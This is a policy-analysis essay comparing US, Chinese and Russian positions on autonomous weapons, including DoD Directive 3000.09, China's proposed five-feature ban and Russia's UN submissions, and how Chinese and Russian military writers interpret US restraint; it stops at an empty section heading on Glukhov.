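# How the US, Chinese and Russian militaries read each other's policies on autonomous weapons

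## What the three militaries have published about autonomous weapons

The US government defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This capability predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably had it in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), in Just Security, an online forum on national security law.

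The US Department of Defense issued an internal policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. China has set out its position since 2018, mostly in papers for a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Russia has sent papers to the same group and to the UN Secretary-General, and it adopted a policy concept for its own armed forces in 2022.

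All of this is published restraint, meaning any public rule, pledge or principle by which a state says it limits autonomy in its weapons. A rival's analysts may believe such a limit, dismiss it as cover for a weapons programme, or ignore it. They may also borrow its wording for their own regulations. Russia (2026) expressed disbelief in a paper for UN consultations on military AI, describing standards of "responsible" use as a way for a few leading states to keep "complete freedom of action" while holding back development in countries they dislike.

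A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a "human on the loop" if it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Many states and campaign groups want a treaty to require "meaningful human control". That standard has no agreed definition, and neither the United States nor Russia accepts it as a legal rule.

Rivals have reason to distrust such texts, because a government can easily promise to keep people in charge of its weapons whether or not it intends to. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and a rival learns little from them alone. Claims about autonomy are harder to check than claims about missile numbers, because autonomy depends largely on software and operating procedure. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the US firm Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive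 described a procedure in which the operator makes the final call on each target. The airframe is the same either way, so a photograph would not show which procedure the crew follows.

### The United States

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as DoD Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved it in January 2023 to replace the November 2012 version. The White House ordered a further update in June 2026, but no revised text appears to have followed by early December. A directive is an order to the Pentagon's own staff, not a statute, and the department can rewrite it.

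Its definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, which the department calls operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in. Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to the human on the loop.

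Whether a weapon is working as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator has chosen the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone sent against one column that a reconnaissance aircraft has just seen is therefore working as a semi-autonomous weapon, while a drone told to destroy any tank of that model within an area is working as an autonomous one. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm against a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them down one by one.

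The Pentagon classifies homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Because the classification depends on how the crew uses the missile, a Russian or Chinese engineer who took one apart could not tell from the hardware which category it belonged to. The directive also excludes several kinds of equipment, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not itself a weapon system.

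For the weapons it does cover, the central requirement is that their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase, which is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who understands how a weapon picks its targets, and who sends it into a certain area for a certain period, may have exercised appropriate judgment even if nobody reviews the individual strikes.

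Other provisions make the phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean avoiding risk by never firing.

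Autonomous weapons outside a list of exemptions must pass two senior reviews in addition to the ordinary procurement process. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the project: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, limits the time and place of attacks, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also verify that test plans and a preliminary legal review are in place.

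The second review comes before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research chief as one of the three reviewers. They check that controls, doctrine and training have worked in demonstrations, that someone will monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have completed their full review. If the department later changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets so substantially that it falls outside what the reviewers approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

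A working group of officials from policy, testing, legal and Joint Staff offices supports the reviewers, and all its members are federal employees or serving military personnel. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the outcome, so a foreign analyst sees the procedure but not the decisions. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and had seen no evidence of a change by March 2023. That record is equally consistent with restraint and with the Pentagon having classed its new weapons as semi-autonomous, so that they never needed the review.

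Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, although the requirement for human judgment still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or massed attack, and that fire at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing at equipment;
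- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jamming.

Any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The one-sentence provision does not define urgency or specify how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the human-judgment requirement, the testing rules and the armed services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. Even so, a war with China or Russia is the most likely source of an urgent need, and a planner in either country would be unwise to count on the senior reviews in wartime.

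The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though people inside and outside the Pentagon have often mistaken it for a ban. It sets out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. Kahn judged the 2023 text close in substance to the 2012 original. The new text added explicit references to AI and to the department's AI ethics principles, set up the working group, and made clear that an old weapon needs review if an upgrade gives it autonomous functions.

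The United States also took a version of this approach abroad when it launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. By the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024, the number was 54, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The Declaration contains ten measures, none of them legally binding, on matters such as compliance with international law, testing, oversight and staff training.

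### China

China's texts mostly offer advice to "countries" in general, including China, whereas the Pentagon published an order to its staff. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* of AI, called on all states, especially major powers, to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through the technology. It wrote that weapons must be under human control and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". It also said that states should exercise self-restraint in research, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life cycle, and treat humans as ultimately responsible. The paper names no Chinese official who must approve a weapon and no procedure that a Chinese weapons designer must follow.

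The most specific Chinese commitment concerns a ban. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the CCW expert group, the government proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, prohibiting the former and regulating the latter. An unacceptable weapon has these basic characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
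2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and extends its own capabilities beyond what people expected.

For weapons with all five features, China suggested a legal instrument modeled on the CCW protocol that bans blinding lasers. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China had offered the same five features in 2018 as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general. By 2022, it used them to identify only the subset it thought should be banned.

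China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all the listed features. Suppose a drone flies into a marked area, recognises armoured vehicles by their shape and destroys them without human approval. If its operators can recall it by radio, it lacks the third feature. If it attacks only armoured vehicles, it lacks the fourth, and if its software stays fixed during the mission, it lacks the fifth. Any one of these would exempt it from the ban. Under the US directive, the same drone is an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon could field it only after both senior reviews or with a waiver. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also reads the list as cumulative, so a system that lacks any one feature may have autonomy as long as human involvement is "appropriate".

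The ban covers only weapons that attack regardless of target and that nobody can call off. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A state therefore gives up very little by promising never to build one, whether or not it is sincere.

China's rule for acceptable weapons is more demanding, at least on paper. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would exclude a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link. The 2022 paper has no rule for weapons that fall between the two categories. One example is a weapon that nobody can stop but that does not learn. It has only some of the features that make a weapon unacceptable, but it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it. China left each state to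 decide the practical measures for acceptable weapons according to its own situation.

Beijing's later statements have not tightened this position. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It added that China does not and will not take part in an AI arms race. The passage on military AI contains neither the five features nor a call for a ban. China's *Working paper* (2025) for that month's meeting of CCW states refers readers back to the 2021 position paper and adds no new limit. *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects Beijing to interpret "human control" in the white paper as supervision "on the loop", with room for swarms and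 automated targeting. The Chinese wording allows this interpretation, since a person who can suspend a weapon satisfies the text without approving any attack.

### Russia

In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Russia reported that in 2022 it had adopted a Concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI, but it did not describe the contents. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) characterises the Concept as a set of internal guidelines on human accountability for AI-enabled systems. It pairs the Concept with Russia's national strategy for developing AI up to 2030, which applies the same framework to military and civilian uses. By the institute's account, Russia bases its stance in Geneva on the 11 guiding principles that the CCW expert group affirmed by consensus in 2019 and on its own working paper of March 2024, which sets out its national approach.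 The institute summarises Russia's position as holding that people, never machines, are accountable for the use of lethal force, and that each state alone decides how to put that accountability into practice.

Russia explained its position in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, also in 2024. It said that the official who assigns a weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use, and must know enough about the weapon to decide whether it is suitable. It called human control an important constraint, but said that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods" and that means other than direct control can provide it. It listed eight such means. Some resemble US policy, such as limits on types of target, duration and area, the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, realistic testing, and trained operators. Russia also included higher reliability, as well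 as supervision of the factory that makes the parts and of the parts' disposal, which stretches the ordinary meaning of human control.

In the same passage, Russia wrote that the control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene to change the weapon's mode or shut it down. A natural reading is that another automated system could intervene instead of a person. Elsewhere in the document, Russia recommended continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency, but only as one of several measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk.

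Russia's definition is also narrow. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Excluding ordnance matters because much of the autonomy now in use is in munitions. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then destroys itself in striking it). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and strike targets with no operator. If those reports are right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Under the Russian definition it could well count as ordnance, which the submission doesn't define, and so be excluded.

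Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons, and holds that existing humanitarian law is enough. It objects to sorting these weapons into "bad" and "good" according to the political preferences of one group of states. This objection conflicts with China's two categories as well as with Western proposals. Russia also holds that each state should conduct its own legal reviews of new weapons, as the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and is not obliged to share the results.

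Russia's views have barely changed. Its 2021 paper already left the forms of control to states, and the June 2026 paper keeps nearly the same list of methods. Russia also rejects its critics' term "meaningful human control", which it regards as having no general relation to law and serving only to politicise discussion. In 2025 it rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as well. The United States objected during the expert group's 2025 sessions that "context-appropriate judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

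### The three positions side by side

The table compares the US directive with the Chinese and Russian papers. The comparison is uneven because the directive sets out an internal procedure, while the papers state positions for diplomatic use.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide | Commanders and operators, using "appropriate levels of human judgment"; no duty to approve each attack | People who keep control and can suspend the weapon at any time; each state picks its own measures | The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use; each state picks the form of control |
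| What is forbidden | No type of weapon; fielding a non-exempt autonomous weapon without senior approval | Nothing yet; China proposes a treaty ban on weapons with all five features | Nothing beyond existing international law |
| Who checks | Three senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding | Each state, by its own mechanism | Each state, through legal reviews that it need not publish |
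| What can be waived | Both senior reviews, by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, in urgent military need | The papers set no procedure to waive | The UN submissions set no procedure to waive |

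## How Chinese military writers read US policy

Chinese military authors follow American work on AI closely, but few discuss the limits the Pentagon has set for itself. A short search in Chinese for the title and number of DoD Directive 3000.09 found two discussions that name it, one from 2023 and one from 2026, both by civilian academics. It found no text on the directive by a serving officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and no Chinese government or military reaction to Washington's Political Declaration. A longer search might find such texts, and officers also write internal studies that outsiders never see.

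Chinese authors in open publications read US policy in four ways. Most say little about its limits on autonomous weapons and study American programmes and strategies instead. A few, mainly university scholars, see the US rules as public relations or as a way to set norms for other countries. Qi Haotian of Peking University treats the rules as real restraint. Others borrow American concepts, such as humans in and out of the loop, without judging whether the US follows them.

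### Programmes before limits

Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* provides the broadest evidence of what Chinese authors notice. It covers every article in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, whose title contained both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). The 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Their authors were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

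Zeng read the articles and used software to count word frequencies. Of the 140 articles, 90 (64%) mention the United States. "USA" is among the 20 most frequent words in the collection, excluding "AI", "intelligent" and "military", and it occurs more often than the names of all other countries combined. Russia, Europe and Japan come next, far behind. The words that most often appear next to "USA" include "AI", "research", "navy", "publishes" and "proposes".

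The first article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and called on China to treat the matter with some urgency. Very few followed until 2015, when interest began to rise quickly. Zeng traces the rise to two American events. In late 2014 the US Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve the US military lead through new technology, which many Chinese strategists took to be mainly about AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

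Chinese writers reacted to both with alarm. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen the gap with potential opponents, and warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, thought a country could fall behind in mechanising its forces or adopting information technology and still catch up, but not in AI: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Hu also co-wrote the most cited article in the collection, on AlphaGo's military potential.

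Zeng concluded that Chinese strategists use the United States as both a yardstick and a role model. Measuring China against it makes them anxious, so they study and copy American ideas and policies. Zeng also found that the Chinese writers wanted to catch up, at a time when many people in Washington said that China had already won the AI race.

Word counts show how often authors mention the United States, but not what they believe about it. One author may write that the US military keeps people in control of its weapons, and another that it only pretends to, and the software counts both as mentions of the United States. The neighbouring words do not help much, because "the US proposes" can introduce a drone programme or an ethics rule. Zeng's findings of anxiety and emulation come from reading the articles, and the passages Zeng quotes concern strategies, projects and breakthroughs. The study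 never mentions Directive 3000.09.

How Zeng chose the articles may partly explain the gap. A Chinese article about "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (致命性自主武器系统) need not have "intelligent" or "military" in its title, so the sample may have missed the legal and ethical writing most likely to discuss limits. The sample also ends in 2022, just before the Pentagon reissued the directive and the United States launched the Declaration.

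Three other surveys drew on different texts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the same database as Zeng but looked for articles on the obstacles to military AI. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) of the US research organisation CNA studied newspaper articles on "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined a year of theory articles in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper.

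| Survey | Texts | Authors or outlets | How the United States appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | 140 database articles, 1988–2022 | Officers, engineers, analysts and academics | Yardstick, role model and source of anxiety |
| Bresnick | 59 articles on obstacles, from 130 on military AI, 2020–2022 | 20 by PLA affiliates, 16 by defence-industry staff, 12 by other academics, 11 by others | Ahead of China, in most authors' view |
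| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles, October 2017 to December 2020 | 69% from the PLA Daily | A military to catch up with or surpass; a cause of civilian deaths |
| Takagi | About 370 theory articles from 2023, 132 of them on military AI | PLA Daily | Home of ChatGPT and other evidence of what AI can do |

None of these researchers set out to study what Chinese authors think of US limits, so the absence of such views from their surveys proves little by itself. Takagi's sample comes closest to a test because it covers every military theory article that the PLA Daily printed in 2023, the year of both the reissued directive and the Declaration. The writers discussed weapons that escape control, biased training data and unintended first strikes, but Takagi reports no comment from them on either American text. However, the sample excluded the newspaper's news and commentary, where a reaction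 to a diplomatic launch would more naturally appear.

Chinese scholarship on American strategy also focuses on programmes. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024) is a journal article on the turn to AI in US military strategy, written by civilian scholars at Shanghai International Studies University. Its abstract lists new organisations, recruitment, research spending, the fusion of civilian and military industry, and technology-sharing with allies, but does not mention any rule that restricts these programmes. Liu and Li advise China to watch American strategy closely and prepare.

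Chinese military writers have practical reasons for this neglect. An analyst who must tell PLA commanders what they may face learns more from a budget line or a weapons test than from a review procedure. The Pentagon also does not have to publish the results of its senior reviews, so the directive gives Chinese readers no figures on how many weapons have been reviewed or approved.

### The rules as image-building

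Zhu Rongsheng, an expert affiliated with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Su Shi, a civil engineering undergraduate at Chang'an University, have come closest to describing the directive as cover. They wrote *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023), a paper on trends in the global governance of AI security, five weeks after the Hague summit at which Washington launched the Declaration. In one heading, they write that the United States is building a "responsible AI" image and competing for international "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms of a debate.

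Zhu and Su discuss the US directive on autonomous weapons through remarks by Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy. By their account, Horowitz said that the January 2023 update would help establish norms for military conduct and show the United States to be a transparent world leader. Zhu and Su infer that Washington wanted to present itself as a model of responsible AI and so gain prestige in international rule-making.

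They made this inference as part of a larger argument about why American and UN officials at the summit talked about regulating military conduct instead of military equipment. They offered three possible reasons. First, nobody has yet defined the technology well enough to say which weapons a treaty should control. Second, technologically strong states may want to secure their advantage before they agree to control any equipment. Third, a state that develops the language and technical tools of "responsible AI" early is better placed to shape international rules. On this view, the leading power gives up little by talking about responsible use, because such talk doesn't restrict the weapons themselves.

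Zhu and Su also cite American officials to support their argument. They quote Michael Kratsios, the White House chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first term, who welcomed the OECD's 2019 AI principles as an agreement among like-minded democracies that reflected their shared values. The G20, which includes China, then adopted principles based on the same text. Zhu and Su also quote an unnamed senior defence official who told the news site Defense One, during the summit, that neither China nor Russia had publicly described procedures to make its military AI safe and reliable. They call this stigmatisation, and reply that the United States has the leading technology, more experience managing it and more experience using it in combat, so its military will naturally write rules sooner than others, including its own allies.

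The Chinese writers accept that the US military makes rules early, and they do not say that the directive is false or that the Pentagon ignores it. They object to how Washington uses those rules in diplomacy. A government may want prestige from a rule and also obey it, so Washington's motives for publicity do not show whether the directive restrains anyone. The Pentagon also issued the first version in 2012, more than ten years before the summit, so a wish to look responsible there can explain the 2023 publicity better than it can explain the policy itself.

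Zhu and Su also omit the strongest evidence for their view, which is the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the list of exempt weapons and the wartime waiver. They describe a group of developed states, rallied by the United States, as holding that today's weapons are under "meaningful human control" (有意义的人类控制). The United States rejects that phrase as a legal standard, so a Chinese reader who relied on their account would think it had promised more than it has, and might later accuse it of breaking a promise it never made.

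Western critics have had a similar suspicion. When the Pentagon adopted its AI ethics principles in 2020, the German broadcaster DW reported that some observers thought they might be "a bit of an ethics-washing project". DW linked the principles to the Pentagon's wish for public trust after a series of controversies, whereas Zhu and Su thought the performance was for foreign governments.

In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a paper on how China and the United States could respond together to military AI, Zhu (2021) collected American statements about keeping people in charge. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but would have to reconsider if rivals such as China and Russia proved more willing to do so. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in 2019 that people would keep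 control of nuclear launch decisions. Ashton Carter said in January 2021 that only the president could order a nuclear strike. Zhu described Carter as the defence secretary, but he had left that post four years earlier and was a private citizen when he made the statement.

Zhu contrasted these statements with the US Air Force's use of AI to improve targeting on the F-35 fighter and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber. Zhu concluded that senior officials were signaling restraint while the military deliberately avoided the question of AI upgrades to platforms that can deliver nuclear weapons. This complaint is easier to test than the one about image-building, because it concerns specific aircraft and a specific function. A pledge that a person must order the launch can be accurate and still fail to reassure, because it does not rule out using AI to help the bomber find its target. A Chinese planner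 who worries about the survival of China's nuclear forces has reason to care about both. Work's remark is a further problem, because a promise that lapses when China automates gives Chinese planners no reason to relax.

PLA Daily authors have judged the United States by its conduct rather than its policy documents. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite a 2020 article by Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan, who claimed that civilians made up a third of those killed by US drone strikes abroad in recent years. Chen and Li argued that institutional rules and ethical principles had struggled to restrain such killing. Most of those strikes came from remotely piloted aircraft whose crews chose the targets, so the criticism concerns whether a person in the loop protects civilians at all, not whether the Pentagon limits autonomy. An American promise of human judgment would therefore not impress Chen and Li. In a March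 2026 statement, China's defence ministry attacked US military AI in harsher terms, invoking the film *The Terminator*.

### Qi Haotian's case for real restraint

*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), published in June 2026 on the website China-US Focus, gives the most favourable Chinese account of US policy. Qi, an associate professor of international studies, wrote that on the American side "restraint has been institutionalized" through Directive 3000.09, and accurately described the directive's human-judgment requirement and two senior reviews. Qi also cited the Political Declaration as a call for lawful use and for safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. No other Chinese author discussed here names the Declaration.

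Qi wrote that China has taken a similar approach in a "somewhat more explicitly regulatory form", citing its calls for human control, its position paper on military AI and its support for rules made through the United Nations. Qi judged these positions "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit" with the American principles of responsible AI, comparing them with those principles in general and not with the text of the directive. The two countries' aims are similar, since both governments speak of safety, law and human responsibility. Their procedures differ more, because China's proposals for international rules are "more explicitly regulatory" but nothing it has published for its own designers is.

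In the Chinese version, Qi makes a weaker claim, that the directive had institutionalised the relevant constraints "to a certain degree" (一定程度的制度化). The English version omits that qualification. The Chinese version appeared the same month in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection on AI development and governance in the two countries. The nouns also differ in meaning, since 约束 is a constraint that binds someone, while "restraint" in English suggests a choice to hold back. It is unclear from the two versions whether the difference reflects caution towards a Chinese audience, courtesy towards an American one or simply the translation. Anyone who quotes the English sentence as a Chinese endorsement of US policy would do better to quote the Chinese one as well.

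The diplomatic setting encouraged generous language. At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the presidents of China and the United States had agreed to hold government talks on AI, and the Tsinghua editors presented the collection as a contribution to those talks. Qi did not mention the directive's waiver or exemptions, or that no weapon is publicly known to have passed the senior review. Qi also did not mention the White House order, issued in the same month as the article, to update the directive.

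Qi was confident in the rules but not about the rivalry around them. Senior American officers had tried to signal restraint, Qi wrote, and China had repeatedly said that it did not want an arms race, but neither side was willing to look weak. Qi warned that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", and recommended a narrow channel for clarifying AI incidents. Qi presented the directive as a reason to think that talks might succeed, not as a reason for China to slow its own programmes.

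By contrast, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, described the rivalry in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Xiao's examples of American conduct are export controls, investment screening and the blacklisting of Chinese firms. Washington defends these as national security measures, but Xiao wrote that China views them as attempts to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony.

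Qi rejected the term "security dilemma" as too mild because it assumes that both sides would be content with the status quo. In Qi's view, each wants to use new technology to change the balance in its own favour. If Xiao is right that each side is arming out of fear, credible evidence of American restraint could calm Chinese planners. If Qi is right, Chinese planners would have cause to compete even if the Pentagon fully complied with Directive 3000.09, because the directive limits how the United States delegates decisions to weapons, not how much military advantage it seeks.

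Xiao and Sun Chenghao, both of the Tsinghua centre, started from a commitment that China had helped to make rather than one that Washington had announced alone. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao called this understanding a valuable precedent. Xiao's 2025 article mentions neither the directive nor the Declaration. In the collection that Xiao and colleagues published in 2026, Sun proposed extending the nuclear principle to other nuclear powers and to some highly destructive conventional weapons.

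### Borrowed terms and the commander's role

China has borrowed most clearly from the United States in its AI strategy. In 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for AI and an accompanying research plan, which many Chinese strategists read as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its own national AI plan. Zeng notes that foreign analysts found close similarities between the American and Chinese documents, in both broad objectives and specific recommendations.

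Zeng hopes that the habit could also spread restraint, because Chinese strategists who watch and copy the Americans could adopt good American norms. Zeng writes that US positions on autonomous weapons have already affected China's "for better or worse", but does not give an example from the 140 articles. China's official papers are evidence against this influence, since they do not adopt the American standard of appropriate human judgment.

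Americans themselves brought some US language on limits to Chinese readers. CSET commissioned a Chinese translation of *人工智能原则* (2019), the ethical principles for AI proposed by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and said it wanted to bring them to a global audience. Chinese scholars have asked for more exchanges of this kind. In the 2021 paper, Zhu suggested that the two governments go through each other's official documents together, and that scholars exchange translations and draw up a shared glossary of AI terms, as Chinese and American experts had done for nuclear security. Zhu's list of American documents to discuss included the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its guidelines on responsible AI, but not Directive 3000.09.

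PLA authors also use American concepts to argue about their own command system. One of the most common is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of combat decisions. Of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied, 34 discuss human-machine teams, and the authors disagree about how to divide the work. Most want people to keep command, especially over strategy. An article from October 2019 argued that commanders at every level must personally make decisions and issue the order to fight, and called total autonomy for machines "a disaster for the whole human race".

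Others leave the weapons far more freedom. In Dong Wei and Gao Kai's 2019 account, people deploy forces, handle targeting, assign missions and define success, and the weapons then reconnoitre, strike and assess the damage by themselves. It is unclear whether "targeting" here means choosing a particular enemy column or only a type of vehicle, a distinction on which the US categories depend. He Lei, writing in the PLA Daily, expected machines to replace people wherever possible, with people working behind the scenes as commanders and staff officers. Some of these arrangements come close to a human on the loop, though He Lei does not say that the staff officers could stop an attack.

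A minority of writers expect people to leave the loop altogether. Citing AlphaGo's victory, Li Minghai predicted in the PLA Daily in 2019 that neural networks able to improve themselves and make strategic decisions would take people "out of the loop". Another author thought AI would run Boyd's cycle so quickly that it would replace human commanders. These are forecasts of what war will require, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the articles may not reflect the systems the PLA is building.

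Chinese military writers who defend human control seldom need American arguments to do so. Several cite Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Others point to the PLA's own history, in which they say flexible tactics that no machine could imitate let a weaker army beat a stronger one. A 2020 PLA Daily article called human control the core of such operations and "an intrinsic requirement of the ethics of war". When the phrase "human in the loop" appears in a PLA newspaper, American readers therefore cannot conclude that US policy persuaded the writer, still less that the writer believes the Pentagon follows it.

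Ethics comes up in 11 of the 52 articles. Writers worry that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, that distance makes killing feel like a video game, and that nobody will be responsible when a machine errs. Chen Cong, a legal writer, proposed in 2018 that if an air defence system must act too fast for people to take part, its developer should be liable for the result. The American directive, by contrast, still calls for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over such weapons.

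In an October 2019 PLA Daily article, Yuan Yi argued that the major powers bear the main responsibility for international rules because they are the main developers and users of autonomous weapons. Yuan wanted one of them to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but did not say which power. The Pentagon's directive, then almost seven years old, could not have counted as such a promise because it bans nothing.

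Later articles again argue for control, on practical grounds. The writers Bresnick studied doubted that current AI is reliable, predictable or explainable enough for war, and feared that it could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or cause unintended escalation. They also expected untrustworthy systems to perform badly in combat. A 2023 article in the PLA Daily, cited by Takagi, called for regulating AI and keeping a human in the loop because AI does not understand ethics or the laws of war. Other contributors to the newspaper that year expected AI to take over planning and then combat, in stages, and one suggested that it might soon outperform most commanders. In Takagi's account, neither side cited American rules to support its case.

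## How Russian military writers read US policy

Russian officers who write about military AI, like their Chinese counterparts, study American programmes far more than American rules. Most of the evidence comes from *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the Russian defence ministry's journal, where officers and military scientists debate how Russia should arm itself and fight. Three of its articles from 2021 and 2022 are available in English translation, and a fourth through an English review. The article on the law of military AI does not mention DoD Directive 3000.09, which was then almost ten years old.

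Other readings appear occasionally. Some generals describe American foreign policy as a disguised bid for world domination, but they do not apply this charge to autonomous weapons. Scholars at a Moscow university credit the United States with more restraint than its policy requires. Russia has copied an American research agency, but none of these writers proposes copying an American rule.

The three translations appeared in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a newsletter produced under a US government contract. American analysts chose the articles, so they may not be the ones Russian officers read most closely. All three date from after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Russian writers had little reason to assume Washington was acting in good faith. A short search in Russian found no later article in the journal about the US directive, but a longer search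 might.

### Glukhov on weapons, budgets and law

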